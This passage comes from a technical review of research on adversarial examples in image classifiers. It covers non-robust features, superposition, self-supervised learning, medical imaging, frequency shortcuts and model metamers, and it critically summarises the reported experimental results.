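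average over k of yₖ · Φ(xₙ, xₖ) · xₖ

plus a remainder. With the common ReLU activation, Φ(xₙ, xₖ) is the chance that a hidden unit with random weights is active for both images, so training images similar to xₙ count for more. The remainder matters less as the number of pixels and the training time grow.

The main theorem gives conditions under which the new network and the reference network agree on an input z. The proof approximates each network's output by an explicit formula. The networks agree if both formulas give values that have the same sign and are far enough from zero. Requiring equal signs nearly assumes the conclusion. Kumano and colleagues partly address this by showing that the signs match when z has a consistent relation to the training images, such as a positive inner product with most images of one class and a negative one with most of the other.

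More pixels always make the conditions easier to meet, while larger perturbations, more images and longer training help only up to a point. The proof requires a width that grows with the square of the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10, that square is about 9 million, before other factors are included. But in tests on synthetic Gaussian data with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units were enough.

The first of the two papers also tested learning from perturbations with deep networks on real images. In the random condition, each label was a random wrong class. In the fixed condition, it was the class after the true one, as in D_det. The last column shows results for training on uniform noise with perturbations added.

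| Dataset | ℓ2 attack, random labels | ℓ2 attack, fixed rule | Attack on a few pixels, random labels | ℓ2 attack on noise, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 28.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 10.5% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 54.9% | 10.2% |

As the theory suggests, a network learned a good deal about CIFAR-10 even from perturbations that changed only a few pixels. The results for perturbations on noise fit the theory less well. In theory, noise should be the easier case, because it has no visible objects to mislead the new network. Accuracy did rise in synthetic tests, from 63% with 100 inputs to 99% with 10,000, but the network learned nothing from CIFAR-10 perturbations on noise. Kumano and colleagues suggested that noise may differ too much from photographs, as with the version of D_NR that started from noise.

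The theorems explain D_rand better than D_det. With two classes, the D_det label is always the opposite of the true one, so the image terms in the simplified classifier no longer cancel. Their sum points from the new label's class towards the other class. If u lies along the same line, the perturbation outweighs this sum only when ε is greater than half the distance between the class averages. A much smaller perturbation can succeed only if the reference model relies on directions in which the classes differ slightly but reliably, which is what the non-robust feature account proposes.

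Kumano and colleagues' main theorems do not distinguish robust from non-robust features. For reversed labels, the researchers added the assumption that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features. The proofs therefore show how perturbations can contain enough class information to train a new network, but not that this information is non-robust. The proofs also describe features as sums of raw training images, whereas deep networks build more abstract features.

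### Features from kernels

A network in the lazy regime also offers a way to list its features explicitly. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used the neural tangent kernel,

Θ(x, x′) = ∇w f(x) · ∇w f(x′)

where ∇w f(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. The kernel measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. In an infinitely wide network it stays constant during training, so the output has an exact formula.

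Let X be the training images and Y their labels, and let vᵢ and λᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the kernel's matrix on X. After training for a time t with learning rate η, the output for x is a sum of terms

(1 − e^(−ηλᵢt)) · (Θ(x, X)·vᵢ) · (vᵢ·Y) / λᵢ

Each term is a feature, and the first factor describes how quickly the network learns it. If a feature's eigenvalue is ten times larger, the network learns it in a tenth of the time.

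Tsilivis and Kempe measured how accurately each feature classified images with and without an attack. The robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues, so a wide network learns them first. It then adds useful non-robust features, which raise its accuracy and lower its robustness. These measurements are more direct evidence of non-robust features than D_det, because each feature is an explicit function that a researcher can compute and display. When the task was to separate cars from airplanes, the leading features looked similar across seven architectures, which fits the idea that attacks transfer because networks share features.

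The kernel can also be used to compute adversarial examples before any network is trained. These examples fooled wide networks trained later, so in that setting the vulnerability comes from the data and the architecture rather than from chance differences between training runs.

Two further findings may help explain why models trained on D_R were not very robust. A classifier that used only the robust features of a standard kernel was not robust. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the kernel of ordinary networks changed quickly during adversarial training, giving more weight to robust features and adding new ones. Adversarial training therefore does more than select from the features a standard network already has.

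Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, proved that features with large eigenvalues are more robust, a pattern that Tsilivis and Kempe had only observed. The reason resembles the one in the Gaussian model, since a change of fixed size matters less along a direction in which the features vary widely. Singh and colleagues scored each direction uᵢ in the representation layer by

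λᵢ · (β·uᵢ)²

where λᵢ is the variance along that direction and β is the final classifier's weights for a class. The score is high if the representation varies a lot along uᵢ and the classifier uses it. Keeping only the highest-scoring directions of already trained networks improved their robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, among other datasets, without slowing them down.

Kernel theory describes ordinary networks only approximately, because their features change during training. *Feature learning* theory models those changes. For data with a specified structure, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proved that standard training leads a two-layer network to a non-robust solution and adversarial training leads it to a robust one.

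### Superposition

The accounts so far attribute fragility to the relation between the data and the attacker's distance measure. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, instead proposed that it comes largely from how networks store features. A layer with n activations can hold only n perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most images, a network can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

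Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. If feature i has strength aᵢ, it adds aᵢ·⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ to the apparent strength of feature j, where fᵢ and fⱼ are their directions. On ordinary images few features are active, and the network can learn a threshold that removes these small errors. An attacker can make the errors add up by changing many features at once. Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.2 with each of 99 others. Changing each of those by 0.05 in the right direction shifts the target by only 0.01 each time, but by about 1.0 in total. The whole change has an ℓ2 size of about 0.5, and a change of that size to the target alone would move it by only 0.5.

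Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Elhage and colleagues had earlier introduced this set-up and suggested the link to adversarial examples. Making the features rarer increases superposition, which the experimenter can measure exactly from the weights. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

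Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the standard network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. But the robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps must matter as well as their amount.

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Reconstruction should be harder when there is more superposition. For ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than less superposition, but robust networks may use fewer directions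 overall, which would make their activations easier to reconstruct even if their features overlapped just as much.

They also counted the autoencoder features that were active in the last group of layers. The average was 126 for clean images, 128 after a single-step attack and 351 after PGD. An attack that works through interference should activate many features, as PGD did. The single-step attack raised the count in earlier layers but barely changed it in the last group.

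### Does superposition compete with non-robust features?

Elimadi (2026) argued in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that the two accounts fit together. On this view, adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less.

Elimadi first repeated the small-network experiment and found that adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard ones. The dropped features tended to interfere more with others. In a second experiment, Elimadi set in advance which of the 100 features were fragile, multiplying 30 by 6.0 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. At each of four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

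The match is exact, but the design made it likely. At the highest sparsity level, an active non-robust feature has a strength of about 0.19, while the attacker's budget is roughly 0.95, five times as large. Dropping such a feature barely increases the network's error, because it contributes about 900 times less to the squared error than an active robust feature. Elimadi also restricted the test to sparsity levels where adversarial training consistently made networks drop more features. Because the networks reconstruct inputs instead of classifying them, "non-robust" here means weak, whereas the original idea was of features that predict a label but are fragile. Elimadi acknowledged that this version is only an approximation.

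The non-robust feature account concerns which patterns in the data predict the label, while superposition concerns how a network represents those patterns. Neither requires the other. The earlier two-feature example has two dimensions, so the features don't need to overlap, but x2 is still fragile because its signal is small. A network could also store only robust features and still be vulnerable because they interfere with each other.

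Interference of that second kind could account for some of the attacks that Nakkiran called bugs. If each network overlaps its features differently, an attack on one network should not fool another or help train it. D_det is harder to explain by superposition, because new networks did learn from its perturbations. Gorton and Lewis suggested that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful computations. For a new network to learn from these perturbations, either different networks must overlap their features in similar ways, or the perturbations must contain patterns that are useful in themselves, as the non-robust feature account holds.

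An experiment could help separate the two effects by changing the amount of superposition in a real classifier while keeping its training data fixed. A network with enough room to store every feature separately should be much more robust if superposition is the main cause, but little more robust if the main cause is small but predictive signals.

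## Do the findings hold for other learning methods and other kinds of image?

Most experiments with the constructed datasets used convolutional networks trained to predict the labels of small photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues also trained networks on D_R and D_NR without labels, and concluded that non-robust features are not really useful. Later work on medical images and on fine detail in photographs gives more support to the original claim that these features are useful.

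### Learning without labels

Supervised learning gives a network the label of every training image. Self-supervised learning instead gives it a task that needs no labels. Li and colleagues used three such methods:

- Contrastive learning makes two randomly altered copies of each image. The network learns to give the two copies similar representations, and to give different images different ones.
- Masked-image modelling hides parts of each image, and the network learns to fill them in.
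- A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images.

After this training, Li and colleagues kept each network's weights fixed and fitted a linear classifier to its representations, using the labels of the same constructed dataset. They then tested the classifier on ordinary images. Because some methods are less accurate than others even on natural images, they reported relative usefulness:

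relative usefulness = (accuracy after training on the constructed dataset) / (accuracy after training on natural images)

Both accuracies come from the same learning method. The datasets were versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, D_R | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
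| CIFAR-10, D_NR | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, D_R | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, D_NR | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues judged each kind of feature by its worst result across the four methods. For CIFAR-10, this was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. For Tiny-ImageNet, the paper gives 0.672 and 0.134, although the lowest values in its table are 0.691 and 0.074. The gap between robust and non-robust features is large either way. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for the learning method they came from.

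### The start image as a competing signal

The low scores for D_NR could also arise because each image still shows its start image, whose class is unrelated to the label. Supervised training favours the faint signal that predicts the label, but training without labels does not favour that signal over the visible object. A representation of the visible object does not help the linear classifier predict D_NR labels.

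The way Li and colleagues built D_NR makes this more likely. They kept each image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from its start image, whereas the 2019 construction set no limit. The total squared difference between the two images is therefore at most 0.25, or an average of about 0.00008 for each of the 3,072 pixel values. The variance of CIFAR-10 pixel values is about 0.06, roughly 700 times as large. Masked-image and diffusion models learn by reducing squared error in predicting pixels or added noise, and representing such a faint pattern reduces that error very little.

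The two-feature example shows how a highly predictive feature can fail this test. Suppose a label-free method must summarise each input as one number and then reconstruct the input from it as accurately as possible. The summary will contain almost nothing but the robust coordinate x1, because x1 varies between −1 and 1 while the fragile coordinate x2 varies only between −0.1 and 0.1. On the original data, a classifier using this summary is 90% accurate. In the ideal D_NR, x1 is unrelated to the label, so accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

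| Relative usefulness in the example | D_R | D_NR |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| One-number summary, learned without labels | 1.00 | 0.56 |

This matches the pattern in Li and colleagues' results, but x2 predicts the label perfectly in the original data. The label-free method misses x2 because x2's values are small.

The label-free methods learned something from D_NR. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, a contrastive network trained on natural CIFAR-10 images reached 78.51% accuracy. If that figure also applies here, a relative usefulness of 0.433 means about 34% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

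### Non-robust images built from label-free models

Li and colleagues also built non-robust datasets from the label-free models. For the contrastive model, they changed an image until its representation was close to that of a target image. For the other two models, they changed the image until the model's output fitted the target. One set of images started from random noise, so no visible object could interfere with the new pattern. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

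| Model used to build the images | Supervised training | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked-image | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Each set of images was most useful to the method that produced it. This pattern is better evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion than the D_NR results, because the start image cannot explain it. Even with access to the labels, supervised training reached only 18.71% on the images built from the contrastive model.

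However, starting D_NR from noise instead of photographs cut supervised accuracy by about half in the 2019 experiments, even though a supervised model had supplied the features. When Li and colleagues started from photographs and used the contrastive model's features, supervised training reached 22.18% accuracy and contrastive training reached 41.80%. Contrastive training had reached an estimated 34% on the supervised D_NR, which is not far below 41.80%. Contrastive training may therefore learn supervised non-robust features almost as well as its own, while supervised training learns few of the contrastive ones.

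### Transfer of attacks between learning methods

If non-robust features are specific to one learning method, adversarial examples should transfer poorly to networks trained with another. Li and colleagues tested this by attacking networks with different losses. Attacks that raised the contrastive loss had little effect on the classification loss, and vice versa.

A further experiment shows how much this depends on the attacker's goal. Without an attack, classification accuracy was 78.51%.

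| Loss used in the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Full contrastive loss, with augmentation and an extra output layer | 70.31% |
| Contrastive loss without either | 59.76% |
| Distance from the original image's representation | 33.20% |
| Classification loss | 0.78% |

The attack did more damage as its goal came closer to changing the predicted class. Li and colleagues accepted that the distinction between learning methods is "not absolute". Weak transfer between losses may mean only that the attacker had a different goal.

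They also ran a fairer test, in which every attack used the classification loss and only the network that supplied the gradients varied. Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between learning methods, even when both networks were ResNets. The learning method therefore strongly affects which fragile patterns a network uses, but those patterns could still predict labels. Under Ilyas and colleagues' account, too, an attack will not transfer to a network that never learned the feature it changes.

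Transfer between learning methods can also be much stronger. Researchers had earlier used slightly robust convolutional networks to make targeted adversarial examples that also fooled CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers and found that examples from adversarially trained models transferred better than those from standard models.

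### Robustness without labels

Li and colleagues also tested whether D_R makes self-supervised networks robust. They used AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Training images | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.22% | 2.33% | 3.41% |
| D_R from a robust supervised network | 0.23% | 2.73% | 2.54% |
| D_R from a robust contrastive network | 1.28% | 1.16% | 1.19% |

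D_R gave almost no robustness under any of these methods. Robust features may still be enough for robustness, because D_R probably still contains fragile features too. Crawford and colleagues found signs of these with supervised training only, but a self-supervised network could also learn them, since nothing in its training favours the robust features.

### Is usefulness across methods the right standard?

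Li and colleagues defended their standard by comparing non-robust features to a backdoor. If someone adds the same meaningless mark to every training image of a class, a network can learn to recognise the class by the mark. High accuracy on marked images would not show that the mark has anything to do with the class. The comparison does not fit the 2019 experiments, because learning such a mark would not have helped the D_det models classify unaltered photographs.

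The two groups also define usefulness differently. The 2019 definition depends only on the data. Li and colleagues call a feature useful if a particular method can learn a good representation from images that contain only that feature, so their definition also depends on the training task. For example, contrastive learning often changes the colours of images at random, which teaches a network to ignore colour. A dataset in which only colour predicted the label would then score badly under Li and colleagues' definition, even though colour helps to distinguish a frog from a fire engine.

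A feature could also be useful for only one task and still reflect something real. Springer and colleagues proposed that many non-robust features are parts of larger visible patterns. If so, these features belong to the object even if a diffusion model doesn't represent them.

Li and colleagues found that several learning methods learn robust features readily, while non-robust features are much harder to learn without labels. A representation meant for many purposes should therefore probably rely on robust features. But the results do not refute the claim that non-robust features predict labels.

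### Medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) kept supervised learning but switched to medical images in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The datasets included tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound.

Mouton and colleagues repeated the D_rand experiment on each dataset, with 100 PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so that a network could not score well just by predicting the most common class.

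All five new networks scored well above chance. On PathMNIST, which has nine classes of tissue, balanced accuracy was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes of chest X-ray, it was 81.62%, compared with 50%. The general pattern was the same with a budget of 8/255. Predictive perturbations therefore also occur outside CIFAR-10 and in images other than photographs of everyday objects.

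Mouton and colleagues concluded that the new networks could only have used non-robust features. But Goh showed for CIFAR-10 that D_rand can also leak robust features, and the medical study had no version of D_det to control for this. The problem could be greatest for PneumoniaMNIST, because it has only two classes and a weak leaked signal only has to indicate which label is more likely.

Two other results are consistent with some leakage in PneumoniaMNIST. The new network's accuracy of 81.62% was close to the 83.68% of an adversarially trained network, and the new network was the only one trained on perturbations that also did well on corrupted images. But AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero, so it had not simply learned to rely on robust features. The PathMNIST result is harder to explain by leakage because the network had to distinguish nine classes.

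### What adversarial training costs and gains

Mouton and colleagues also compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, both on ordinary images and on images corrupted by noise, blur, compression or changes in contrast. OctMNIST contains retinal scans in four classes.

| Training | PathMNIST, ordinary | PathMNIST, corrupted | OctMNIST, ordinary | OctMNIST, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
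| Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 72.60% | 60.90% |

On corrupted OctMNIST images, the standard network did little better than the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about ten points on ordinary images but raised it by 33 points on corrupted ones. It improved accuracy on corrupted images in every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST.

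Mouton and colleagues attributed these differences to non-robust features, which raise accuracy on familiar images and lower it when conditions change. This is plausible, but adversarial training also exposes the network to many altered images, which could by itself help with noise and blur. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that augmentation aimed at the corruptions might narrow the gap.

Earlier results on CIFAR-10 suggest that it could. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared adversarial training with AutoAugment, a varied set of image transformations chosen to improve clean accuracy. They removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes because the test included those corruptions.

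| Training | Clean images | Average over 15 corruptions | Fog | Contrast | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3% | 77.3% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 67.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 81.0% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 82.8% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 86.1% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 78.3% |

AutoAugment, which does not train against attacks, gave higher accuracy than adversarial training on both clean and corrupted images. Adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced it on foggy and low-contrast ones. A feature that survives small adversarial changes may therefore fail under a large, natural change. A network can also become more reliable on corrupted images without losing accuracy on clean ones.

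The medical study has other limits. Mouton and colleagues used one convolutional architecture and reduced every image to 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than the images doctors use. They also tested artificial corruptions instead of images from other hospitals or scanners. Larger images would keep fine detail that could add non-robust features or make the robust ones more accurate.

### A mixed result from drone detection

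Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, applied a similar test to a detector that separates drones from everything else. They built a version of D_rand with the labels "drone" and "not a drone". New detectors trained on the strongest perturbations did no better than guessing on the original test images, but performance improved as the perturbations became smaller.

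This is only weak evidence against the 2019 findings. The larger ℓ∞ budgets were 0.25 and 0.5, which let every pixel value change by a quarter or half of its full range. Such changes are easy to see and can also damage robust features. At 4/255, the original detectors were still fairly robust, so the attacks could transfer little information. Lau and colleagues also used fixed image representations from ImageNet and trained only the final part of each detector, which limited the new features it could learn. Still, the study shows that a network can be fragile even when a new model does not learn the task from its perturbations.

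### Fine detail in unaltered photographs

D_NR, D_rand and D_det all depend on a trained network to find the non-robust features. Yin and colleagues also found predictive patterns that are hard to see, but they did so without a reference model or an attack. They divided photographs into low frequencies, which are gradual changes across large areas, and high frequencies, which are fine detail. A high-pass filter removes the low frequencies, and a low-pass filter removes the high ones.

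Yin and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 networks on filtered ImageNet photographs. With a strong high-pass filter, the images looked almost blank to people, yet a network classified more than 50% of them correctly. Accuracy was above 30% with a strong low-pass filter, which made the images look like simple blobs of colour. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time.

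The high-pass result answers one objection to the constructed datasets, because no earlier network had labelled these images or added anything to them. The predictive patterns must therefore come from the photographs. In their published response, Engstrom and colleagues said the finding complemented their own, because both show that models will use predictive patterns that people cannot make sense of.

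However, patterns that are hard to see can still be meaningful. Yin and colleagues could make the filtered images visible by increasing their contrast, so people may miss some of these patterns only because they are faint. The experiment also shows only what a network can learn when nothing else is available, not what it uses in a normal photograph.

Other evidence suggests that standard networks do depend on fine detail. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 18.6% when a strong low-pass filter removed the high frequencies. A network trained to be more sensitive to low frequencies scored 78.3% on the same images. The filtered images still contained enough information to identify most objects, but the standard network could not use it well, perhaps partly because the images looked unfamiliar.

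Non-robust features are not the same as high-frequency patterns. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations for a standard network were spread across all frequencies, although they contained more fine detail than natural images do. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency. Standard networks were also sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. Removing fine detail, for example by compressing images, therefore does not make a network robust, because an attacker can use the remaining frequencies.

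### Vision transformers and full ImageNet

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns to combine information from them. Studies from 2021 suggest that transformers depend less on fine detail than convolutional networks do. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) found that removing high frequencies from images reduced accuracy more sharply for convolutional networks than for transformers.

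*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reached a similar conclusion by restricting attacks to certain frequencies. When the attack budget grew from 0.001 to 0.01, the accuracy of one convolutional network fell from 75.0% to 59.0% under low-frequency attacks, but from 47.0% to 3.3% under high-frequency ones. Transformers were less sensitive to high-frequency attacks, though adding convolutional blocks made them more sensitive.

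This difference complicates Li and colleagues' comparison of learning methods, because their masked-image model was a small vision transformer, while their supervised and contrastive models were ResNets. The transformer had the lowest CIFAR-10 score on D_NR, 0.307, which could be partly due to its architecture. The contrastive score of 0.433 is a fairer measure of what changes when a network learns without labels.

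Transformers still learn predictive patterns that people would not choose. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies, about 5% of those in an image, that are enough for a network to recognise a class. They found such shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on the full ImageNet dataset. In an extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of photographs of window screens, but 94% of the same photographs after a filter removed all but the shortcut frequencies.

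Most of these shortcuts correspond to textures. Classes with shortcuts did better than other classes on new photographs and on corrupted ones, where much of the texture remained. They did worse on cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions, where the texture was missing or different. A predictive pattern can therefore help or hurt when conditions change, depending on whether the change preserves it.

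Under a single-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the networks were more accurate on classes with shortcuts than on the others, so the shortcuts were not especially fragile. Wang and colleagues suggested that small adversarial changes do little to alter textures. However, the networks were also more accurate on these classes without an attack. A single-step attack is also weak, and stronger attacks might give a different result.

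## Do people and other networks recognise images matched to a network's features?

Feature matching can also directly test whether a network and a person use the same features. If two images have the same representation but look different to a person, the representation has lost a difference that matters to people. Adversarial examples show the opposite mismatch, in which the network responds to a difference that people ignore.

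A mismatch can occur even when the network uses the visible object. In the two-feature example, the standard model uses the robust coordinate x1, but a small change in the fragile coordinate x2 can cancel out a complete reversal of x1.

### What people see in matched images

Engstrom and colleagues judged by eye that images matched to a robust network looked like their targets, while those matched to a standard network often looked more like their start images. They found the same contrast when they changed an image to maximise a single activation. For a robust network, maximising a given activation produced the same recognisable pattern from different start images, and the test photographs that activated it most also contained that pattern. By stopping early, they could add stripes or red limbs to an otherwise intact photograph. For a standard network, the results mostly looked meaningless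 or resembled the start image.

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) tested whether online workers recognise matched images in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* For each network, they generated images to match 100 target images, starting from random pixels. In one task, workers saw a matched image and chose whether the target or the start image looked more like it. In another, they assigned each matched image to one of three targets, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

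| Network | Training | Chose the target over the start image | Picked the right target out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 38.8% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.2% | 38.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Adversarial | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Standard | 5.3% | 38.4% |

These results confirm the contrast that Engstrom and colleagues saw. The first task is lenient, because a matched image only has to look more like the target than like noise. But when workers had to choose among three similar photographs, they still picked the right target 97.1% of the time for images matched to the robust ResNet-50's features.

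Images matched to a robust network's features are not always recognisable. The robust VGG16 had a robust accuracy of 48.4%, close to the ResNet-18's 50.9%, but people usually thought its matched images looked more like noise than like the targets.

The search method also matters. Nanda and colleagues changed the objective to look for matches that would seem as different as possible from the target:

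‖g(x) − g(x_t)‖₂ / ‖g(x_t)‖₂ − λ · d(x, x_t)

Here x_t is the target, λ sets the balance between the two terms, and d is LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look to people. LPIPS uses the early layers of a trained network, tuned on human judgements. With the ordinary objective, 51% of the robust ResNet-50's matched images were closer by LPIPS to the target than to the start image. With the new objective, this fell to 14%, and it was 11% or less for every other robust network.

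So even a robust network can give nearly the same representation to images that look unrelated. Ordinary gradient descent seldom ends at such images, so D_R looks natural partly because of the search method. The size of the effect is uncertain, because LPIPS was used both to find these images and to score them, and no workers judged them. LPIPS is also stricter than people, who chose the target for 99.5% of the robust ResNet-50's ordinary matches.

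### Model metamers, layer by layer

Vision scientists use the word "metamers" for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks. They started from noise and changed it until the activations it produced at a chosen layer matched those of a natural image or sound. Each layer depends only on the one before it, so all later layers match too, and the network gives both inputs the same label. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of random pairs match each other, and the network's label stayed the same.

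Participants saw each image, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Feather and colleagues tested five networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on larger datasets. For most networks, people could recognise metamers from the early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell for metamers from later layers and was near chance for those from the last layers. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern.

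Feather and colleagues also tested hearing, using two networks trained to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. They asked listeners to choose from 793 possible words. Recognition again fell sharply at late layers, where the metamers sounded like noise.

Metamers were still hard for people to recognise when networks were trained without labels or on images with altered textures, which make networks rely more on shape. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in both vision and hearing, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not give the same benefit. But late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than natural images and sounds. The near-perfect scores in Nanda and colleagues' study are consistent with this, because picking the matching photograph from a short list is easier than naming an object.

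Greater robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet with similar robustness. Metamers were much more recognisable for the version that smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution than for the version that began with a block modelled on the primate visual cortex.

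A network can be robust without having recognisable metamers, or the reverse, because the two properties concern different kinds of image change. A network is robust if small changes that people ignore do not alter its output. Its metamers are recognisable if people still give an image the same label after any change, however large, that leaves the network's activations the same. Adversarial training directly enforces only robustness.

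### Recognition by other networks

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on all the others. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but recognised those from adversarially trained ResNet-50s better. Average recognition by other networks correlated closely with human recognition across 219 layers of vision networks and 144 layers of hearing networks. Feather and colleagues concluded that much of the mismatch with people comes from peculiarities of individual networks, some of which adversarial training removes.

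Poor recognition of metamers is compatible with the results for D_NR, where new networks learned to classify photographs from images matched to a standard network. A network already trained on photographs may fail to recognise a metamer because the metamer looks nothing like a photograph, whereas a network trained on matched images can learn whatever pattern predicts their labels. Poor recognition therefore does not show that a metamer lacks useful features.

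If peculiarities of single networks make metamers unrecognisable, matching several networks should make them easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing an image to match each network in a group in turn, with ten steps per network. Metamers from the late layers of groups of convolutional networks stayed recognisable. On average, classification networks recognised about 42% of late-layer metamers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

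Groups of vision transformers did worse. Metamers from robust transformers looked natural, but other networks often failed to recognise them. Lukas and colleagues tested recognition with networks and measured appearance with automatic image-quality scores, so results for people could differ.

Even for a single standard network, a different search can find images that are easier to recognise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients for images that preserve a network's response. For late layers, these images differed more from the original photograph than metamers did, yet other networks recognised them far better. The images that leave a representation almost unchanged therefore include recognisable ones as well as noise, and metamers are not a representative sample of them.

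Networks can also be insensitive to some of the same changes in an image. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) used 80 image classifiers from 15 architecture families to predict people's brain responses to photographs. They then made 9,000 images, each of which kept one family's predictions nearly the same as for a target photograph. Other families' predictions changed more. The average error was 0.413 for other families and 0.087 within the same family, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs.

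Transfer also depended on direction, since images made for one family could preserve a second family's predictions better than images made for the second preserved the first's. These patterns were highly consistent across different sets of target photographs. However, the predictions were only for two visual areas, V1 and hV4, and the study did not test whether people could recognise the images.

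### Using matched images to compare networks

Researchers often compare networks by recording their activations on the same photographs. A popular measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA(A, B) = ‖cov(A, B)‖² / ( ‖cov(A, A)‖ · ‖cov(B, B)‖ )

A and B hold the two networks' activations, cov is the matrix of covariances between them, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1. If each network has a single activation, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two activations.

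Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, argued that this method overestimates similarity because features occur together in photographs. Jones's blog post *a better index of similarity* gives the example of one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects their tails. Suppose that 40 of 100 photographs show both ears and a tail, five show only ears, five only a tail, and 50 neither. The CKA is then about 0.64, although the networks detect different features.

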